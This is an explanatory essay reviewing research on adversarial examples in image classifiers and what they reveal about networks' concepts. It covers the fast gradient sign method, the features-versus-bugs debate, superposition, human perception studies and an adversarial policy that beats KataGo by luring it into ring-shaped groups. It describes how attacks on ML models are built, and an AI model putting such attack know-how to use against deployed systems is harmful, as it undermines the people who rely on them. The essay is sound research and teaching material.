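If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out, typically moving the total by √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015. Choosing the signs well moves the total 388 times as far. If the classifier converts its total into a probability in the usual way, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of a label from 5% to 95%. In general, well-chosen signs move the total by εmn, where ε is the change per input, m is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of inputs.

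This helps explain how networks biased towards smooth functions can still change their answers abruptly. A weighted sum is as smooth as a function can be, because it changes at a constant rate in any direction. But with 150,528 inputs, an attacker can move a long way through the space of images without noticeably changing any one pixel.

Neural networks aren't simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If so, an attack designed for a linear model should work on them too. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

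x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss for each pixel, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, digits remain readable at ε = 0.25 because nearly every pixel is either black or white. At that setting, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong. A more complex network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

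Goodfellow and colleagues also found evidence against the comparison with rational numbers. When they varied ε in a fixed direction, the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches instead of scattered points. An attack therefore only needs roughly the right direction, and networks trained for the same task will probably share many such directions because they learn similar weights. When a linear classifier and a more complex network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

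Some less linear models, such as radial basis function networks, did behave differently. Each unit in these networks responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. They misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but their average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Responding only to nearby inputs lowered their confidence on unfamiliar images, but it also made them generalise poorly to ordinary ones, such as familiar digits drawn in a new way.

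Later evidence went against the strict version of this theory, in which a network is approximately linear around each image. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation and reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses more of these pieces than a path in a random direction. The network's output can still change steadily along a path that crosses many pieces, so small changes may add up anyway. But the calculation also doesn't explain why training spreads weight over so many pixels in patterns that people don't use.

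### Two spheres

A classifier can be right on almost all randomly chosen inputs even when nearly every one of them is close to an input it gets wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which sphere. The right answer depends only on the distance from the centre, so there is no doubt about the correct boundary.

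After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors while staying on the same sphere, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were an average of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

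A simpler network shows how a model can learn the wrong concept and still answer test questions correctly. It squares 500 measurements of the input, multiplies each square by a number αᵢ, and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 αᵢ values were outside that range. Some were too high and others too low, so they balanced out on nearly every random point, but an attacker can find points where they don't.

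With unlimited training data, the same network learned the correct rule. But when the researchers started it at a perfect solution that did not yet minimize the loss, further training improved its average loss and made its worst case much worse. Adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps. The training objective rewarded confidence on typical points, which doesn't guarantee getting every point right.

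Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the limit is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, a region holding 1% of the surface has to extend almost to the equator, where most points are.

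Geometry limits robustness less for real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an actual network with 0.7% errors, the average was 1.3, so geometry didn't force its errors to be so close. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a later theorem showing that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data are spread out in certain ways, such as evenly over a high-dimensional cube, and another showing that they aren't inevitable if each class occupies a sufficiently small region. People can classify the altered photographs correctly, which suggests that the geometry of photographs doesn't make these particular errors unavoidable.

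### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its outputs have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two labels, y = +1 or −1, they distinguish features as follows.

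- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E means the average over the data. On average, its sign matches the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robust if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. It still points to the right label under the worst allowed change.
- A useful, non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but isn't γ-robust for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

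Suppose a classifier has to distinguish cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two measurements. The first, a visible shape, averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second, a faint pattern in the pixels, averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. An attacker may shift either measurement by 0.2. If the measurements follow bell curves, each gives these results when used alone:

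| | Visible shape | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy under attack | 79% | 2% |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |

Standard training favours the faint pattern because it predicts the label better, and the loss doesn't depend on whether people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

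To find out whether real datasets contain such patterns, they built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they altered a photograph of a cat slightly until a standard network classified it as a deer, then labelled it "deer", although it still looked like a cat. After doing this for every training image, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their normal labels.

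If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each new label at random, so the visible content was almost unrelated to the label. In a harder version, they shifted each class to the next one, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary cats deer and get nearly everything wrong. The researchers ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

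| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 tests | Accuracy on ordinary simplified ImageNet tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with normal labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% and 11% accuracy. In the harder version, the network learned to recognise deer even though every training image labelled "deer" looked like a cat to people. The alterations must have contained something also present in real photographs of deer.

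Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, which had learned from images altered during training to raise its error. For each training photograph, they adjusted another randomly chosen image until this robust network represented both in nearly the same way, then gave the adjusted image the photograph's label. With standard training on these images, a network classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and 48.2% under attack with ε = 0.25, where ε limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With standard training on the original photographs, a network scored 95.25% and 4.49%. Changing only the data therefore made the resulting network much more robust. However, making the data required an already robust network, which scored 82.48% under the same attack.

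The theory also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same faint patterns. The researchers trained five architectures on the images altered towards the next label. The architectures that scored higher on ordinary tests were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for another network.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that engineers need to build human priors into training to make networks both robust and understandable. This is close to the third premise. On this account, the network's concept of a deer differs from ours because the network uses real information that we ignore, and more photographs of the same kind would only confirm that this information is useful.

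### Replies to the experiment

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. According to the journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), commenters Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the experiment with images that look mislabelled. The disagreement was mainly about how to interpret the experiment.

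One worry was that the alterations contained faint traces of visible, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. When trained on the CIFAR-10 images with random new labels, it classified ordinary test images with 23.5% accuracy, so part of the original result may have come from such traces. But it scored only 6.81%, below chance, when trained on the images altered towards the next label. The next-label images are therefore much better evidence for non-robust features, even though the original experiment's accuracy was lower with them.

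In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also showed a weakness in the formal definitions. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as both useful and non-robust. Such a mixture can't explain the harder experiment, because an attack would reverse only its useless part, and the new network would then learn the wrong labels from the useful part.

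*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images haven't been altered. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace argued that this is a form of distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that label could pick up the same association.

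In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that features pass from one network to the other, but argued that their theory predicts this. If the first network's errors came only from useless quirks, copying those quirks wouldn't help the second network classify real photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found adversarial examples that do come from such quirks. The usual attack lowers the loss for a wrong label on one network. Nakkiran also required that ten other networks still give the right label. He then repeated the experiment that moves every class to the next one.

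| Attack on CIFAR-10 images | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Trained on the results: accuracy with normal labels | Trained on the results: accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost every time but rarely transferred, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. It learned to call cats deer, matching their labels. The top row shows that even with the usual attack, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns. Under a different limit on the size of the changes, the order reversed, with 33.2% for normal labels and 27.3% for shifted ones. How much of an adversarial example consists of useful features therefore depends on how it is made.

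Nakkiran also invented a task with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images were entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could still tell black from white if each pixel value changed by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. Changing pixel values by 0.01 was then enough to change the network's answer on almost all test images. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

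Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can also come from bugs, but claimed that fixing the bugs won't be enough because useful non-robust features would remain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (a 2023 re-examination of non-robust features) describes the theory as attributing vulnerability purely to the data. Engstrom and colleagues expressly denied this in their reply, writing that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the fragile patterns. If so, a model with a different architecture could avoid learning them even when trained on the same photographs, which is the kind of bias the third premise requires.

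### Interference between features

More recent explanations of adversarial examples focus on how networks represent features internally. A layer with 512 units may have to represent thousands of features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied how small networks do this through superposition, in which each feature is a direction in the layer's activity and the directions overlap slightly. Superposition fits the earlier finding that single units seemed no more meaningful than random combinations of units, since a feature need not correspond to any one unit.

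The overlaps cause interference. If feature i has activity aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction scaled to length 1, then the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

On a natural image, only a few features are active, so the sum stays small. But suppose the direction for "ostrich" overlaps by 0.02 with each of 500 unrelated features. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 adds 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1 to the ostrich reading, as much as a real ostrich might. Small changes add up across features here, just as they add up across pixels in the linear calculation.

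Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then rebuild them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the training data, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

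Evidence from full-sized networks is less direct because nobody can yet control their superposition independently. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which should reproduce a network's activity less accurately when superposition is greater, and found that the autoencoders were more accurate on more robust versions of an ImageNet classifier. They take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, and suggest that the alterations in the mislabelled-image experiment activated overlapping combinations of useful circuits.

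In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the directions a network had learned in an artificial classification task to predict which change to an input would be the most effective attack. They then ran a standard attack that didn't use their theory. The predicted and actual changes had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they made the arrangement of features in two networks more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image classifiers also showed the structure the theory predicted.

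Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Early experiments on digits support the claim that it isn't necessary. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a linear classifier as easily as they fooled deeper networks, even though the classifier had only 784 inputs and ten outputs, with no hidden layer that had to fit extra features.

### Directions in which the data barely vary

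Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture them as lying on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. A network sees almost no training images away from this surface, so it may behave well on the surface and unpredictably elsewhere. Tanay and Griffin made a related suggestion in 2016, that a network's decision boundary can tilt until it runs close to the data in directions where the data vary little. However, Salvatore and colleagues point out that Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold too. The search on the two spheres also found some there.

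Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, trace adversarial examples to the way networks learn. Gradient descent is slow to learn directions in which the data barely vary, much as it is slow to learn high frequencies. If the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, a robust classifier also needs the low-variance ones, and training may end before the network has learned to use them properly.

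If this account is right, more thorough training should make networks more robust. Haldar and colleagues improved robustness significantly without adversarial training, either by training for longer or by using second-order methods, which adjust for the differences in variance. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's activity during training, suppressed the improvement.

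### Which explanations are compatible

Several of these accounts can be true at once because they describe different stages of the same process. The data may contain faint patterns that predict the labels, training gives weight to them, the network stores them in overlapping directions, and an attacker combines many small changes along those directions. The theorem about spheres limits how robust a network can be on some kinds of data, but real networks can be much less robust than this limit allows for any of these reasons. Nakkiran's examples are also consistent with these accounts, as long as not every adversarial example has to come from useful features.

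Explanations of adversarial examples still disagree about whether a network with enough room to keep every feature separate would be robust. It should be if superposition is the only cause, but if non-robust features are a cause, the network would still use any faint pattern that predicts the label. Results on longer training also differ. Haldar and colleagues found that it helps, but it made networks more vulnerable on Nakkiran's black and white images and in one of the sphere experiments. Longer training may help when the remaining errors involve subtle but real patterns, and hurt when the network can only fit wrong labels or become more confident.

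Salvatore and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had not reached a consensus on what causes adversarial examples. Their account starts from the perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. The experiment that relabelled each class as the next one is still the most informative for choosing between more training and a different inductive bias. It showed that a network can learn to recognise deer even when every training picture labelled "deer" looks like a cat to people, so good performance on photographs of deer doesn't require anything like the human concept.

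## What adversarial examples show about a network's concepts

Adversarial examples seem to show that a network's concepts differ from ours. In the best-known case, a change too small to see makes a classifier label a photo of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The classifier's concept of a gibbon therefore includes an image that ours does not. Concepts that cover different things are different concepts, so the network must have learned to sort animals in a non-human way.

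The point about extensions is sound as long as people would call the altered picture a panda. But a difference in extension can be trivial, as when two people disagree about whether one wolf-dog is a dog. Someone can also have the right concept and misapply it, as when a person who understands multiplication says that 7 × 8 is 54. So whether the network's concepts are non-human depends on how much the extensions differ, and on whether people would do better if someone searched for pictures that fool them.

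### Human and non-human concepts in the same network

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could rely on shape or other cues that people notice, such as shoelaces. It could also rely on a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or on an accidental pattern in the dataset, such as the background. Any of these cues can produce the right answers on photographs.

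Engineers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, and the result works well even with little new data. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that networks learn more than patterns specific to their first dataset. He cites a method by Been Kim and colleagues as evidence that networks learn human concepts. They collect images that show a concept, such as the colour red, and images that don't. They find the direction in a layer's activity that best separates the two groups, push the activity along that direction, and check whether the network's answers change. One network used red to recognise fire engines, and another associated aprons with women.

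If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction the method finds for "basketball" may represent "orange" instead. Researchers also cannot use the method to look for concepts that people lack, because they would have to supply examples of them.

Freiesleben writes that adversarial attacks would be impossible if networks had learned "all and only human concepts", which is a much weaker claim than that they have learned no human concepts. It may still be too strong, since some adversarial examples, such as Nakkiran's, exploit quirks of a single network, and a network with human concepts could have quirks too. Freiesleben also identifies two more specific faults. One is that the network gives features the wrong weight. Even if a panda's altered texture resembles a gibbon's, its shape should count for more. The other appears in a case he cites where buying a bird can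 make an applicant eligible for a loan. People with pets may repay their loans more often, but buying a pet doesn't make anybody more creditworthy. The loan model may have a good concept of a pet and still use it wrongly when assessing applicants.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, suggest why a classifier might not need human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and they use the same concepts for many tasks. A classifier has one task, which it can often do using shortcuts, and its training doesn't require it to communicate. On this reasoning, language models should have more human-like concepts than image classifiers, since they learn from human communication and perform many tasks. Freiesleben similarly expects models that generate images or text to be more promising than classifiers, because generating something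 requires a richer set of concepts.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, questions whether the patterns that networks use are mistakes at all. He starts from the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that some of these patterns predict the labels of new photographs, which means they can't be random noise. They may not be properties of the animals either. They could instead be what engineers call artifacts, which are regular by-products of the way a device or method processes its input.

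A network's faint patterns could be useful for prediction but partly a product of the network. Lens flare is a familiar comparison, since the streaks in a photograph show where the sun was, although there were no streaks in the sky. Something similar happens when we add smooth waves together to approximate a signal that jumps from 0 to 1. Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.09, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot reliably marks the position of the jump but gives the wrong value for the signal.

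They could also be real features that people don't perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner thinks this possibility reopens Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue". Quine replied to the riddle that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, so the categories that seem natural to us are ones that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust "green", but it doesn't show that other categories would predict less well. Networks have now found categories that seem unnatural to us but predict well. Buckner speculates that similar patterns, spread along a whole protein chain, may help networks predict how proteins fold.

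He recommends identifying artifacts by checking whether very different learning methods find the same pattern, and whether people can use it to change something in the world. He also warns that adversarial images usually have no ground truth, because somebody generated them solely to make people and networks disagree. This is a serious problem for an image built up from static, but less so for a slightly altered photograph of a panda, because the photographed animal was a panda.

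Whether a faint pattern is real or an artifact matters a great deal for science but often less for alignment. This is because a user who asks a robot to protect people means "people" in the ordinary sense, even if another category would predict the labels better. The exceptions are tasks where users want the best prediction, such as finding tumours in scans. Requiring the system to use human concepts for these tasks could make it less accurate.

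### How much of image space a network counts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much the extensions differ. Nobody can list a network's whole perceptual manifold for "cat", so they sampled it by running their search from random static until the network's confidence passed 90%.

They then estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λᵢ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

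(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The other measure estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of samples. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half the samples in one dimension, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. An accurate estimate for a high-dimensional set would take an impossibly large number of samples, so the large estimates are lower bounds.

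| Images of one CIFAR-10 class (3,072 dimensions available) | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confidently accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confidently accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

These differences in dimension imply far larger differences in volume, because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction allowed ten distinguishable steps, a 10-dimensional set would contain 10¹⁰ images and a 3,060-dimensional one 10³⁰⁶⁰. Salvatore and colleagues therefore call the mismatch exponential misalignment. It also appears with larger pictures. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the set for one class had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

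They found much the same in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text instead of choosing from fixed labels. They searched for images whose match with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" scored at least 0.6. The participation ratio was above 135,000, and the samples looked like noise. A string of random letters gave a similar result. Ordinary photographs usually score only about 0.3 on simple descriptions, and static about 0.25, so a threshold of 0.6 excludes nearly every real photograph of a bedroom. The result is therefore weak evidence about where CLIP's concept of a bedroom ends, but it does show that a search can find static that CLIP scores as a better match for a description than real photographs.

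Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because of this excess of dimensions. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every image, so a picture of a dog is almost always close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. In their simplified model, each dimension that the set lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The expected squared distance is about 500 for sets with few dimensions and about 50 for sets that extend in nearly every direction.

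The theory predicts that more robust networks will have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from random images. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which was trained to reduce the dimension. However, the sampling method probably accounts for part of this pattern. Every sample starts as static, which varies in all directions, and stops changing once the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the finished samples are still almost entirely static, so their set has nearly the full dimension. Low robustness and high dimension are therefore partly two measurements of the same thing, and the correlation can't show which causes the other.

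Samples from a network with a robust accuracy of 43% still looked like noise in every class. The most robust network illustrated, at 71%, produced a few recognisable animals, in the classes with the lowest participation ratios: deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140). Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which samples varied matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance.

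The comparison with people is incomplete, though, because Salvatore and colleagues compared everything a network accepts only with natural photographs. People accept far more than photographs, and recognise cats in drawings, in mosaics and on badly tuned televisions. Any viewer will also still see a cat in a photograph after faint speckle is added independently at each pixel, so the set of images people accept as cats extends at least a short way in all 3,072 directions. The human figure must therefore be higher than 10, but nobody has measured it.

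Freiesleben and König raise a different problem with such tests. Networks trained on the same data, with similar test scores, disagree with each other on inputs far from that data, because training didn't determine their answers there. They write that asking for such answers is like asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology. They accept that it can help with debugging and checking robustness, but for most other purposes they want to know how a model behaves where it is qualified. The label a network gives to static may therefore be poor evidence of the concept it uses on photographs. This is a reasonable defence of a program that sorts holiday pictures, but it doesn't help with the fourth premise, which concerns inputs found by search.

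### Small changes that alter what people see

Adversarial examples would be weaker evidence that networks have non-human concepts if similar attacks also worked on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that image changes selected for fooling many different networks also influenced the answers of people who saw the pictures only briefly. The researchers had matched the networks' input to the early stages of human vision. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that subtle changes affect people.

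In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes. They showed people images designed to fool networks, including some that looked like television static, and asked which label a machine would choose. People did better than chance. But Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Even reliable predictions would not show that people share a network's concepts, because people can predict an answer they think is wrong.

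In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much stronger effects on people. They altered photographs to change a network's answer, then showed them to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The largest change in the main comparison had a length of 30, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 don't affect what people see.

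Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes designed to fool a standard network had almost no effect on people. When they designed the changes using a robust network, meaning one trained on adversarial images, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When they designed the changes to steer people towards a particular animal, people picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference to the disruption. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted robust networks.

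A length of 30 corresponds to moving every colour value by about 8% of its range, two and a half times the 8/255 limit common in tests on CIFAR-10. The altered pictures also contain visible traces of the new animal. If a picture of a dog has gained enough of a bird's features, a person who answers "bird" may be describing what is now there. The experiment shows that pictures people classify differently can lie surprisingly close together, but not that people make the errors that standard networks make.

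*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on AI alignment, raises the worry that a network trained to recognise birds may have learned a "squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds. An attack that works on both a robust network and people suggests that the two draw some boundaries in similar places. The essay presents this as an encouraging clue that better training methods could remove most adversarial examples. A commenter replied that adversarial training may only teach a network to give less weight to certain features, without fixing the underlying problem. The commenter also worried that human values might have adversarial examples of their own.

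The experiment also helps with the gap in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison. When Gaziv and colleagues started from static instead of photographs, people still picked the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals weren't convincing. The static lies about 112 from plain grey, so a change of 30 leaves most of it in place. If the added changes have a participation ratio of 20, about the same as natural photographs, the ratio for the finished images would be about 4,300. This figure is rough, and people can choose the right one of nine buttons without confidently seeing the animal. But it suggests that the human extension could have hundreds of times more dimensions than a collection of photographs and still fall far short of the 130,000 dimensions of a standard network.

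A brief glance is also a poor guide to what a human concept covers. Someone who mistakes a coat on a chair for an intruder can turn on the light, walk over and touch it. Even the longest viewing time in these experiments, 0.8 seconds, leaves little time to reconsider. A glance may be the fairer comparison for a scientist asking whether networks resemble human vision, because a classifier also produces its label after a single pass. But users who tell a robot to protect people mean anything they would call a person after looking properly.

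### Different images with the same internal activity

Adversarial examples show where a network separates two pictures that people treat alike. Networks also treat alike many pictures that look completely different to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied these cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different things that look the same to an observer. For example, a screen can imitate the yellow of a lemon by mixing red and green light. Any system that recognises a cat in different lighting has to ignore some differences, so metamers are not a defect in themselves. The question is whether networks ignore the same differences as people.

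To create a metamer for a network, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity that a photograph caused in one layer, then adjusted the pixels of an image of random noise until it caused nearly the same activity. All later layers receive their input from that layer, so they responded almost identically, and the network gave both images the same label. People then tried to place each new image in one of 16 categories. If a network discarded only the information that people discard, people should have recognised its metamers.

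Metamers from early layers often resembled the original photograph, but those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people identified them at close to chance. This happened in all ten standard image networks, including three that had ranked among the top four at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas. It also happened in networks trained without labels and in two speech networks, where people mostly couldn't recognise metamers from late layers as words. Changes to architecture and training made metamers easier to recognise, but in every network those from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

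When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often transfer between networks. The metamer result fits Buckner's category of artifacts better than the idea of real features that only machines perceive. Feather and colleagues also found that some changes made metamers more recognisable to people without making the network more robust to adversarial examples, so fixing one mismatch with human perception doesn't guarantee fixing the other.

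How human-like a network appears also depends on the search. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) asked people whether such an image looked more like the original photograph or the static it had started from. People chose the photograph 5% of the time for a standard ImageNet network and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Nanda and colleagues then changed the search to also maximize how different the images looked from the photograph, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. Nearly every network, including the robust ones, then scored close to zero.

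The 99.5% figure therefore applies to the images that an ordinary search tends to find. The test was also easier than naming one of 16 categories, since an image only had to look more like the photograph than like static. Together with Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, these results suggest that robust networks agree with people over a larger region of image space than standard networks do. A search for images on which robust networks and people disagree still finds them outside that region.

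### Superhuman Go programs and ring-shaped groups

When an image classifier labels static as a cat, the label usually has no consequences, and people can argue about what the static shows. In the board game Go, a mistake can lose the game, and the rules decide who wins. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Strong players judge throughout the game which groups are "alive", meaning the opponent can't capture them.

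Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, its network evaluates many possible continuations, which Go programmers count as visits. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could only make legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies.

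The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, then trained a new attacker. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then captured the whole group. It won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo without search, and 95.7% at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

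The attacker played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The researchers compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or left it broken. The activity differed sharply in a few parts of one late layer. Later training against the attack changed activity in those parts in a similar way, which suggests that the fault lies in how the network represents ring-shaped groups.

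One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo can check its network's first judgment by searching ahead, but this helped only partly. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo without the passing rule still lost 72% of 50 games. More search lets it detect the danger sooner, but the positions it reaches are still evaluated by the same network, which misjudges rings.

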